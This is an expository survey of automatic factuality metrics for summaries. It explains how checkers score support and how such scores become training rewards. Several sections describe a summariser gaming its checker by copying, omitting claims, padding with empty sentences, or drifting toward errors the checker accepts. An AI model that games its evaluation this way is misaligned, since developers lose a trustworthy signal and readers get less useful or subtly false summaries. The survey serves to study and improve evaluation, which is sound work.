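# Can a summariser satisfy a factuality metric without being faithful?

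## What a factuality metric measures, and the ways to raise it

A factuality metric is an automatic score for how well a source document supports the claims in a text written from it. The text may be a summary, or a long answer that a language model writes from retrieved passages (retrieval-augmented generation). Human checking is expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 for each machine-written biography their annotators checked. Other models therefore do most of the judging now. A model that judges whether a source supports a claim, a sentence or a whole summary is called a checker.

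Developers first used factuality scores to compare finished systems. They now also use them in training as a reward, the number a model is trained to increase. This can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises the score in a way that does not serve the goal behind it. A summary should tell the reader what matters in the source and report it accurately. A factuality metric measures only accuracy, and is only as reliable as the checker's judgements.

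### Support and truth

A summary is faithful when its source supports every claim in it. Whether the source is right about the world does not enter into it. Take an invented notice from a local paper:

> Engineers inspected the Mill Lane footbridge in January and found rust in two of its six supports. The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge from 3 March. Repairs should take eight months and cost about £400,000. Councillors have not decided whether to run a shuttle bus.

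And a summary of it:

> The council will close the Mill Lane footbridge on 3 March after engineers found rust in two of its supports. The bridge opened in 1931. A shuttle bus will run during the repairs.

The first sentence is faithful. If the engineers miscounted and three supports have rusted, it is false but still faithful. The sentence with the opening date is unfaithful because the notice does not give that date, though the date may well be correct. The shuttle bus is in the notice, but as an open question, and the summary presents it as a plan.

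Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave these faults their usual names. The bus is an intrinsic hallucination, which misrepresents material from the source, and the date is an extrinsic one, which adds material from elsewhere. If the date is right, it is also a "factual hallucination", which Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept where it makes a better summary. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, were stricter and counted even an accurate addition as an inconsistency. This difference hardly mattered for the systems of 2020, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues found were wrong. Newer models presumably add more background that is true, so the two standards should lead to different judgements more often now.

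The literature uses "factuality" to mean either factuality with respect to a given context or factuality with respect to the world. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. A factuality metric for summaries measures the first.

### How the checkers arrive at a number

One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. Natural language inference (NLI) models detect this relation by taking a premise and a hypothesis and returning probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. They can miss an unsupported sentence when used in the most obvious way, with the whole source as premise and the whole summary as hypothesis. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the last of three summary sentences has no support in the article, yet the model gives the summary a 0.91 probability of being entailed.

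Their remedy, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every source-summary pair. In its simplest version, each summary sentence's score is its highest entailment score against any source sentence, and the summary's score is the mean of these. On the same example, the three sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, for a mean of 0.67. Laban and colleagues note that removing the third sentence would raise the score to 0.985. This removes a real error, so the higher score is deserved. But deleting any sentence that scores below the mean raises the mean, and an accurate paraphrase may also score below it.

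Other users count the sentences that pass a threshold instead of averaging their scores. *Faithful by Design* (2026), which scored 1,800 generated summaries of clinical trials with a small NLI model, defines its faithfulness score as the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5. A summariser trained on that score would gain a good deal by raising a sentence's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, but nothing by raising it from 0.55 to 0.95.

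Question-answering metrics take more steps. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces one called QAGS. A program first picks out names and noun phrases from the summary. A question-writing model then produces questions that have those phrases as answers, and QAGS keeps the 20 most probable. An answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, and the score is the average word overlap between the two answers. The paper gives the example of a rugby summary that credits Kevin Sinfield with his first try of the season. Asked who scored it, the answering model returns Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the article, so the question earns no credit. The shuttle bus would be a harder case. "What will run during the repairs?" ought to have no answer in the notice, but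 a model that looks for a matching phrase might return "a shuttle bus" from both texts, which would count as perfect agreement.

Developers also train checkers directly on pairs of source and claim, labelled supported or unsupported, but it is hard to get enough pairs with subtle errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) uses GPT-4 to generate them. For each separate fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then writes a document that mentions all of these sentences. That document supports the claim. A second document leaves out one of the sentences, so it probably does not support the claim, and GPT-4 checks for cases where it still does and removes them. The trained checker gives a document and a claim a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the usual pass mark. If there are several documents, the highest score counts. The strongest version has 770 million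 parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on the paper's benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost. The low cost matters a lot when the checker is used in training, because it has to be called on every text the training run samples.

A sentence is a coarse unit for any of this. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Their metric, FActScore, therefore scores claim by claim. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, names the two steps: atomic fact generation, which breaks the text into short statements with one piece of information each, and atomic fact validation, which looks each one up in a knowledge source. With $A_y$ for the list of facts in a text $y$, and $C$ for the knowledge source, the score is

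$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

This quantity is factual precision. The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that the knowledge source does not contradict itself, and that every fact is equally important. The last assumption needs the most attention, because the closing date matters more than the bridge's existence to someone who crosses the footbridge every morning.

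The remaining method is to ask a large language model to judge the response. Jacovi and colleagues give the judge the user's request, the document and the full response, and the judge marks the response accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. They averaged the results from three judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) because models tend to favour their own output. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the same prompts and updates the judges. A prompted judge can also check claims one at a time. In the medical-note task that *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes, the organisers had Gemma 4 31B verify the atomic claims in each note. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, caution that a prompted judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source, which would make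 the metric test whether claims are true rather than whether the source supports them.

Nearly all of these procedures start from the summary and check its claims against the source, so they don't penalise it for leaving facts out. One exception is QuestEval, a question-answering metric that *TRUE* (2022) covers, which also writes questions about the source and looks for the answers in the summary. The medical-note organisers gave separate marks for coverage and conciseness. Jacovi and colleagues added a filter in which the judges first decide whether a response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. These checks are additions to the support score, so a developer who uses only that score as a reward does not get them.

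### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the text-generating model (the policy) writes a summary, the checker scores it, and an update makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, did this with an NLI model, whose reward arrives once, at the end of the summary, as the logarithm of the entailment probability. They worried from the start that such a reward would push the policy towards copied or uninformative summaries, so they added a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the combined reward is

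$$r=(1-\alpha)\,r^{\text{NLI}}+\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi^{\text{start}}(\text{token})}{\pi^{\text{now}}(\text{token})},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the starting model or the current policy gives to the token.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the policy switches to a summary that raises the entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The entailment part of the reward grows by 0.9 × (log 0.9 − log 0.5), or about 0.53. Each token that the policy now produces with twice its original probability adds 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, to the penalty. The change therefore raises the total reward if it involves up to seven such tokens, and lowers it if it involves eight or more. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the starting model, so it is small for a brief or copied summary to which the starting model already assigned a fairly high probability.

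In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) study a simpler reward for long answers, the share of sentences that a checker finds supported. The standard training algorithm in this setting is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same question, eight in their runs, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an above-average answer becomes more likely, including tokens in sentences that did not contribute to the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no sampling during training. The developer scores pairs of answers beforehand, labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trains the model to favour it.

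A system can exploit a score without changing the model by selecting among the model's outputs. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, used a variant that took four candidates with different degrees of copying and picked the one that copied least among those a checker accepted. Selection relies on telling consistent text from inconsistent text. Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent sentence, and it chose the consistent one 72.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

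Generating more candidates also makes the checker more likely to accept an unfaithful one. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unfaithful summary one time in five, and the model writes eight unfaithful summaries of the same article. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A similar effect may explain a 2019 experiment by Falke and others, cited by Laban and colleagues, in which reranking summaries by an NLI score increased the number of consistency errors.

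A score can also be used to filter data before training. For one comparison model, Roit and colleagues discarded every training example whose reference summary the NLI model did not classify as entailed, which left only 60% of their news dataset. Filtering removes bad examples that the summariser would otherwise learn to imitate, but it also favours whatever style of summary the NLI model tends to classify as entailed.

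### Four ways up

A model that learns to paraphrase and condense without mistakes will raise any of these scores, but there are also four ways to raise them that are easier to learn.

**Copying** reuses word sequences from the source. Researchers call the result extractive, and reworded text abstractive. Copying is very safe. Wang and colleagues point out that their score reaches its maximum when the summary is the source itself, and they told their human annotators to mark copied article sentences as consistent. A copied sentence can also be a good one. "The council voted on Tuesday to close the bridge from 3 March" would serve well in a summary of the footbridge notice. Copying works less well for longer or scattered sources, when the reader wants the information brought together. Pham and colleagues cite research on generative search engines in which more precise citations went along with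 more copying and lower perceived usefulness.

*Newsroom* (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018) defines two measures of copying, coverage and density. An algorithm goes through the summary and, at each point, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that fall inside these runs. Density is the sum of the squared run lengths divided by the number of words in the summary, which is the length of the run that the average word belongs to. A ten-word summary with copied runs of three and four words has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. If the seven copied words formed one run, coverage would still be 0.7, but density would be 4.9. Density also depends on summary length. A summary copied from the article as a single run has a density equal to its word count, so a fall in density can just mean shorter summaries.

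Pham and colleagues use copy share, the fraction of words inside verbatim matches that meet a minimum length. Unlike coverage, copy share excludes the isolated words that any two texts on the same subject will share. They call a sentence copied if its copy share exceeds a threshold, and authored otherwise.

None of the three measures assesses faithfulness. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a source in which Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes playing football, and a summary that reads "Jenny likes playing football". Every word of the summary comes from the source, so its coverage is a perfect 1.0, but the claim is wrong.

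**Omission** means leaving out claims or details so that the summary can't get them wrong. Suppose a model could make five claims about an article, whose probabilities of being supported are 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and it drops the riskiest first. The last column assumes that errors in different claims are independent.

| Claims kept | Mean precision | Expected supported claims | Expected unsupported claims | Chance that all are supported |
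|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.848 | 4.24 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Three | 0.947 | 2.84 | 0.16 | 0.85 |
| One | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Cutting two claims adds ten points of precision and loses a third of the supported content. As long as the claims differ in risk, further cuts keep raising precision, down to a single claim, because the riskiest remaining claim is always less likely than average to be supported. The incentive to cut is even stronger under an all-or-nothing judge like that of Jacovi and colleagues, because going from five claims to three more than doubles the chance that the summary passes.

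Omitting some claims is sensible. Dropping only the 0.60 claim loses 0.6 of an expected supported claim and removes 0.4 of an expected error, which is over half of the total expected error. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's record might well accept that trade. But precision doesn't account for how many supported claims are worth losing to remove one error, and it also rises when the model goes on to drop the claim with a 0.95 chance of being supported.

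In the extreme case, the model declines to answer. Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision and not recall, and that a model that abstains often or writes fewer facts may score higher. In their table, ChatGPT scored 58.3% on the biographies it agreed to write, but it abstained on 14.2% of the requests. Counting each abstention as zero would lower its score to 50.0%. InstructGPT almost never abstained, so its score of 42.5% would barely change.

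**Empty text** can pass the checker without informing the reader. If a model adds five sentences such as "The article discusses a footbridge" to the five claims above, and the checker accepts them all, mean precision rises from 0.848 to 0.924, but the expected number of errors stays at 0.76. This padding doesn't help with an all-or-nothing judge, which rejects any answer containing a bad claim.

Pham and colleagues test for empty sentences, which they call vacuous, by running the checker again with the user's question in place of the source passages. A sentence is vacuous if the question alone supports it. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song. The test needs a question, which an ordinary summary doesn't have.

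Vague answers fall between omission and emptiness. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this reply. Cases like this led them to add their filter for responses that do not address the request.

**Errors the checker accepts** are claims that pass the check although the source does not support them, and they make a summary unfaithful in the strict sense. Copying, thinness and padding make a summary less useful, but the source can still support every statement in it. The shuttle bus claim would be an accepted error if a checker gave enough weight to the words the claim shares with the notice.

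Checkers make such mistakes often enough to matter. Jacovi and colleagues compared their three judges with human labels on 402 responses. With the best prompt for each, the judges passed 32% to 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded. Those judges were 2024 models assessing whole responses, where one small error makes the entire response ungrounded. Single sentences are easier to judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared newer judges with one human annotator on 492 summary sentences, and the most accurate, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the benchmark. Those disagreements include sound sentences that the judge rejected as well as errors that it passed.

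An error rate measured on ordinary summaries may not hold for a policy that trains against the checker. If the checker accepts 95% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, the same five claims, with their true precision of 0.848, get a measured score of 0.85. If the policy then drifts towards the kinds of error that the checker accepts 90% of the time, the measured score rises to 0.94 with as many false claims as before. A developer could not tell from the score alone whether this had happened or the model had dropped its two riskiest claims. To find out, the developer needs a held-out checker that never served as the training reward, or human raters who read the summary against the source. The held-out checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses.

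## Summarisers that score higher because they copy more

By 2021 several groups had published methods for making summarisers more faithful. They usually showed that human raters or a checker found fewer unsupported claims in the new system's summaries than in a baseline's. Ladhak and colleagues pointed out that copying more of the source also reduces unsupported claims, so a new method could do better in this comparison just by rewording less. Readers couldn't tell whether this had happened unless the paper also reported how much its system copied. There was already some reason to suspect it, because *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a question-answering metric, had found that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences became more abstractive.

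### Comparing against a control that copies as much

Ladhak and colleagues replaced the single baseline with a series of control models that copy to different degrees, none of them trained specifically for faithfulness. They measured the coverage of every reference summary in the training data and sorted the examples into four groups, from least to most copied. They then fine-tuned BART, a 406-million-parameter model that was standard at the time, on each group separately. A fifth model, also without faithfulness training, was fine-tuned on all the data and served as the ordinary baseline.

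Each model then summarised 200 articles, and three crowdworkers per summary judged whether the article supported everything in it. A model's faithfulness score is the percentage of "supported" verdicts. Plotting the four control models' scores against their coverage gives a curve that shows how much faithfulness a developer can get from copying alone. Ladhak and colleagues then compare any other system's score with the curve's value at that system's coverage. They call the difference effective faithfulness, and count a method as an improvement only if its score is above the curve.

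The study used Gigaword, where the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and Wikihow, where it condenses a paragraph of instructions into one sentence. It avoided CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which are more popular news datasets, because CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries copy so much from the articles and about 77% of XSum's contain hallucinations.

On Gigaword, the control models were 72% faithful at 50% coverage, 80% at 61%, 87% at 74% and 89% at 87%. More copying therefore raised faithfulness a lot at first, then very little. The two columns in the paper's table of Wikihow control models seem to be swapped, since the baseline's figures appear in the opposite order in a later table. With the columns corrected, faithfulness on Wikihow rises from 81% at 68% coverage to 90% at 91% coverage.

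The test covered two earlier methods. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst. The other method trains only on the words in each reference summary that are accepted by DAE, a checker that judges the grammatical links between words. The "against the curve" columns below assume that the curve is straight between neighbouring control models.

| System | Gigaword coverage | Rated faithful | Against the curve | Wikihow coverage | Rated faithful | Against the curve |
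|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | −0.6 | 84.9 | 87.8 | −0.9 |
| DAE training | 78.2 | 86.3 | −1.2 | 84.2 | 88.8 | +0.3 |
| Selector, balanced | 64.6 | 84.2 | +2.5 | 78.7 | 87.8 | +1.2 |
| Selector, strict | 79.9 | 88.0 | +0.1 | 84.7 | 89.2 | +0.5 |

The two earlier methods, Loss Truncation and DAE training, both scored higher than the baseline on both datasets, but they also copied more. Loss Truncation stays below the curve on both datasets, and DAE training gets above it only on Wikihow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

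The Gigaword numbers don't quite support that. The curve rises only about 0.6 points between the baseline's coverage and Loss Truncation's, but Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points, so extra copying at the curve's rate would explain about a sixth of the gain. The rest was possible because the baseline started so far below the curve. A safer conclusion is that neither method reliably beats a plain BART trained on the part of the data that copies more, which is a poor result for methods designed to improve faithfulness. Each score is based on 200 articles and has a sampling error of one or two points, so most of the small differences in the table could be noise.

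Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, takes four candidate summaries from the four control models and picks the least copied one that a checker accepts. The checker is FactCC, an entailment model trained on artificially corrupted sentences. The original version transferred poorly, so they had to fine-tune it on their human verdicts. In its balanced setting on Gigaword, the selector copied much less than the baseline and was slightly more faithful. For one Wikihow paragraph, about describing "any people who take part in your study", Loss Truncation produced "Describe people who take part in your study." The selector chose "Describe all participants thoroughly and with care", which includes more of the source's advice while copying less of its wording.

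Better selection could improve results much further. Using human judgements to select among four models' Gigaword headlines gave a set that was 98% faithful at 64% coverage. The same judgements were used to score the headlines, so this is an upper bound that a deployed system couldn't expect to reach. But it means that at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline for nearly every article.

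### Changing how much one model copies

The most abstractive control model may have learned to invent details as well as to reword, because the references that reword the most presumably also contain the most invented detail. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoided this problem by keeping the trained model fixed and changing how much it copied during decoding, the stage at which it picks its words.

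Normally the decoder looks for the summary to which the model gives the highest probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiply that probability by a discount for every fragment copied from the source. For a fragment $f$ of $|f|$ words, the discount is

$$\lambda_h(|f|)=2^{-|f|^2/h^2},$$

where $h$ is the length at which the discount equals one half. With $h=4$, a copied run of four words halves the summary's probability and a run of eight words cuts it to a sixteenth. Two separate runs of four words cut it only to a quarter. The decoder can therefore keep the source's vocabulary as long as it breaks up long quotations. Dividing by the discount instead of multiplying turns the penalty into a reward for copying.

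They measured the result with an abstractiveness score that combines several kinds of word overlap and equals 0% for sentences copied in their original order. They applied the method to BART models trained on CNN/DailyMail, on XSum and on Multi-News, where each summary covers a cluster of articles. They collected human judgements of 10,200 summaries across 17 settings. To keep the task short, crowdworkers judged one randomly chosen sentence per summary against the nine most similar sentences in the source. Their faithfulness rates correlated at 0.88 with those of professional editors who had read the complete summaries and articles.

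| Training data | Decoding | Abstractiveness (%) | Sentences rated faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Copying rewarded, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Unchanged | 17.6 | 91.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Copying penalised, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Copying penalised, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7 |
| XSum | Copying rewarded, h = 1 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| XSum | Unchanged | 80.8 | 45.3 |
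| XSum | Copying penalised, h = 2 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

Within each model, more rewording means more errors. But the two models are far apart even when they copy to a similar degree. The CNN/DailyMail model at 71% abstractiveness is much more faithful than the XSum model at 56%. Dreyer and colleagues fit a straight line for each model and read off its faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness, which gives 84.4% for CNN/DailyMail and 56.7% for XSum. (The XSum figure is an extrapolation, since that model never got below 55.8%.)

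Training data probably explains most of this gap, since many XSum references contain claims that the article doesn't support. Dreyer and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on Multi-News, training one model on inputs cut to 800 words and another on inputs cut to 500, with the same reference summaries. At 50% abstractiveness, the 800-word model was 68.9% faithful and the 500-word model was 64.4% faithful. The references still mention things from the removed text, so the 500-word model was trained more often to write things its input didn't contain.

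The study also offers some evidence that heavy copying can make summaries less useful. Raters compared the CNN/DailyMail model's ordinary summaries with those written under the milder penalty, and found the reworded version more informative in 46.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 36.5%. The reworded version's lead on coherence was much smaller, at 39.2% to 36.7%. But the reworded summaries were 4.2 points less faithful, so which version is better may depend on whether the reader values informativeness or accuracy more. More rewording brought no benefit for the XSum model, which already reworded nearly everything.

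Dreyer and colleagues propose settling such disagreements with a combined score that gives faithfulness twice the weight of abstractiveness. The CNN/DailyMail model scores higher at its most abstractive, when nearly one sentence in four is unfaithful, than with unchanged decoding, when one in eleven is. Few people who rely on summaries would prefer the more abstractive version. The control curve of Ladhak and colleagues has the advantage of not requiring a weighting between the two qualities.

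### Checkers that overrate copying

In both studies, human raters judged summaries that copy more to be more faithful, so higher scores for copied text are partly justified. They become misleading when they rise with copying more than human ratings do. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested this on human-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems. DAE's scores correlated at 0.76 with density, the length of the copied runs, but at only 0.38 with the human ratings. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.36.

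Although density doesn't measure faithfulness, it predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. It also ranked 81% of system pairs correctly for faithfulness, compared with 80% for DAE and 79% for FactCC. But when Durmus and colleagues kept only the systems that reworded a lot and still had high human ratings, all three measures ranked about 40% of pairs correctly or slightly fewer, which is worse than chance. A developer of a good abstractive summariser most needs to compare systems like these.

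Durmus and colleagues then trained a checker with a penalty for encoding density in its internal representation. It ranked 85% of all pairs correctly and 59% of the difficult ones, so the dependence on copying is at least partly avoidable.

Dreyer and colleagues' comparison of CNN/DailyMail systems shows how large the effect can be. An older model built to copy words from the source scored 90.7% on FactCC, and BART scored 75.9%. Human raters put them at 92.5% and 91.2%, so the copying model's lead was about 15 points on FactCC but only about one point with people. Copying doesn't explain all of FactCC's mistakes. A third system scored 11 points higher than BART on FactCC, although people rated it 10 points lower and it copied slightly less than BART did.

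### Copied sentences that mislead

All of this assumes that copied text is faithful. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) tested that assumption in *Extractive is not Faithful* with 16 extractive summarisers, which build summaries entirely from sentences or parts of sentences in the source. Each system summarised the same 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two annotators independently checked each of the 1,600 summaries for five kinds of problem, then discussed most of their differences.

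| Problem | What happens in the summary | Share of summaries | Does the source still entail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "she" or "that" now refers to something else | 3.9% | No |
| Incomplete coreference | The word has no clear referent | 15.4% | Usually |
| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or fragment attaches to the wrong statement | 1.1% | No |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word such as "but" has lost its other half | 10.7% | Usually |
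| Other misleading selection | The choice of sentences leaves a wrong impression | 4.9% | Usually |

One of the articles, about Mount Everest, opens by saying that most climbers who try for the summit fail. The next two sentences say that they leave behind thousands of pounds of trash. A sentence beginning "That's why" then reports that an Indian army team plans to climb the mountain and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste. One system extracted the sentences about the failed climbs and the army team but skipped the two about trash, so its summary gives the failed climbs as the reason for the team's expedition.

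Every word of that summary comes from the article, so coverage is 100%. A checker like SummaC, which compares sentences one pair at a time, would find an exact match for each summary sentence and should return a score close to the maximum. QAGS builds its questions around names and noun phrases, so they probably wouldn't cover why the team was going. The false claim arises only from putting the two sentences next to each other.

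The remedy is to replace "That" with what it referred to in the article. Zhang and colleagues wrote a small program that makes such replacements, and it corrected 16 of the 28 genuine coreference errors it was given.

At least one problem appeared in 30.3% of the summaries. That is high for copied text, but most of these problems fall outside the strict definition of unfaithfulness. If the source contains "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", the summary "He eats an apple" is formally supported, even though a reader may think "he" is Jack. Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse produce claims that the source doesn't support, and together they affect at most 81 of the 1,600 summaries, or 5%. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that about 30% of abstractive summaries on the same dataset were not entailed by their source, so copying was much safer by this standard.

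The error rate depends heavily on how the system copies. It was lowest when the system took the first three sentences of the article, since opening sentences tend to follow from one another. It was highest for a system that picked parts of sentences to match the reference summary as closely as possible. A language model can change a pronoun to a name while it copies, so these error rates presumably overstate the problem for current summarisers.

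Standard metrics mostly missed the problems. Their correlations with the annotators' total count of problems, where 1 would be perfect agreement, were 0.11 for FactCC, 0.05 for DAE and 0.17 for the question-answering metric QuestEval. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in the two texts, did best of the existing metrics at 0.37. Zhang and colleagues' own metric, ExtEval, reached 0.54, helped by being designed around the same list of problems. Its test for incorrect coreference was right 28 times out of 32 but missed more than half of the cases people found.

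### Fewer new words can mean fewer inventions

A defender of the earlier methods could reply that a more faithful summary should contain fewer new words, because invented names and dates are new words. Removing them raises coverage even though the summariser hasn't copied anything more. For example, a 20-word summary with 14 words from the source has a coverage of 70%. Deleting three invented words leaves 14 out of 17, or 82%.

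In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to correct XSum summaries by PEGASUS, another summariser of BART's generation. The annotators found factual errors in 71% of the summaries and edited those to make them faithful, with as few changes as possible. One summary placed a disputed scene of an iguana fleeing from snakes in *Planet Earth II*, a title the article never mentions. The annotator wrote an instruction to remove the title.

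Average coverage rose from 0.70 in the original summaries to 0.79 in the human-edited set. The share of words that don't occur in the article fell from 0.79 to 0.70, on a measure that evidently counts more words as new. The summaries also became roughly an eighth shorter, if the average compression ratios are a fair guide. DAE's score rose from 0.69 to 0.90, and a second checker's score also rose substantially.

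The annotators had no score to maximise and no reason to avoid rewording, yet their summaries became less abstractive, like those of a system that copies more. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing unsupported material can explain this, and the most common instructions were to remove or replace information. They didn't work out how much of the loss came from removal and how much from replacement with the article's own words.

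This weakens any argument that infers evasion from higher coverage alone. It affects the control curve less, because a method that removed inventions and kept good paraphrases should gain more faithfulness per point of coverage than a model that merely copies more, and so should score above the curve. A developer could also check density, since deleting an invented name may join two short copied runs but won't produce the long runs that come from copying whole clauses.

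### Measurements on newer models

BART and PEGASUS are much smaller than current language models, which can reword a news article with far fewer mistakes. The tradeoff still appears in recent work, but the tests are weaker than the one Ladhak and colleagues designed. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used MiniCheck to score the faithfulness of summaries of retrieved documents. Extractive summaries had the highest average faithfulness, and abstractive ones overlapped most with the reference answers. Extracting passages first and then writing from them kept faithfulness about as high as pure extraction and achieved some of the abstractive summaries' gain in overlap. However, these faithfulness scores depend on MiniCheck, which may share the weaknesses of FactCC and DAE.

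*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) found the same pattern in question answering, using human labels. It compared answers from six models in RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators have marked the hallucinated words, and the models that copied more hallucinated less. The paper treats copying as a way to reduce hallucination and trains a model to prefer answers that copy heavily. With only six models, other differences between them could explain the pattern.

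Iyer and Caragea (2026), in *BLooP*, directly changed how much models copy, using a method similar to Dreyer and colleagues' copying reward. At each step, the method adds a fixed bonus to every word that would complete a two-word sequence from the source. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bonus makes such a word about 20 times as likely relative to the alternatives. Copying increased in all three models they tested, all from 2024. On CNN/DailyMail, Llama with the bonus produced half as many of the reference summaries' words that weren't in the source as it did without it.

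Iyer and Caragea report that the method significantly improves faithfulness, based on human comparisons for 50 articles. Raters preferred the new summary in nine cases (18%) and the old one in four (8%), and called the rest ties. If each preference had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The new summaries narrowly lost on informativeness, 48% to 52%. Iyer and Caragea acknowledge the tradeoff and argue that it is favourable. But they have no control that copies equally, so their result leaves open the same question that Ladhak and colleagues raised about Loss Truncation.

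*Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compares eight prompting strategies with three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, on eight datasets. Prompts that made a model reason explicitly often brought its summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful to the source. The reasoning models' summaries tended to be more faithful but less close to the references. Having a reasoning model reason for longer didn't reliably help and sometimes made its summaries less consistent with the source. Yuan and Zhang don't measure copying, so the reasoning models may be more faithful because they paraphrase more carefully or because they stay closer to the source's wording.

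## Training a news summariser on an entailment reward

The studies above used a checker to choose among finished summaries or screen the training data. Roit and colleagues (2023) used the checker's output as the reward. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Entailment Feedback (RLEF), further trains a working news summariser to write summaries that an NLI model classifies as entailed by the article. The models are now several generations old, but the paper is still useful because human raters judged the same summariser with and without the reward.

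### One-sentence summaries and a single verdict

Most of the experiments use XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. A BBC article usually opens with a sentence that sums up the story. XSum uses that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. Journalists put names, ages and places in the opening sentence and don't always repeat them, so a reference summary can contain details that the source doesn't support. Roit and colleagues cite an estimate that the source text entails only 20% of the reference summaries.

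A summariser that imitates these references learns to include such details, and it has to guess when the article doesn't supply them. In one example from the paper, the summariser reports a fall in operating profits "for the second year in a row", but the article mentions only a recent fall and a warning from the year before. Roit and colleagues chose XSum to see whether a reward could undo what a summariser had learned from the data.

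The summariser started as T5, a Google language model, after ordinary fine-tuning on XSum. The main version has 11 billion parameters. The checker, taken from *TRUE*, was another T5 of the same size that had been trained to judge entailment on a public dataset unrelated to summarisation. The reward is the logarithm of the checker's entailment probability for the finished summary, so this stage of training needs no reference summaries.

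An XSum summary is a single sentence, so the checker gives one verdict on the whole of it, and a single unsupported detail, such as a person's age, should make the summary fail. The reward also doesn't indicate which words were at fault. Cutting every doubtful detail is therefore an easy way to raise the reward.

The logarithm gives most weight to the worst summaries, so the gain in reward can outweigh the KL penalty for rewriting a summary that the checker firmly rejects, but only for small edits to one that it half accepts. In the earlier example, with the penalty's weight α at 0.1, raising the entailment probability from 0.5 to 0.9 outweighed the penalty on only seven tokens whose probability had doubled. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.5 outweighs the penalty on about 50, which is more than a whole summary contains. With α at 0.2, the numbers fall to three and 22.

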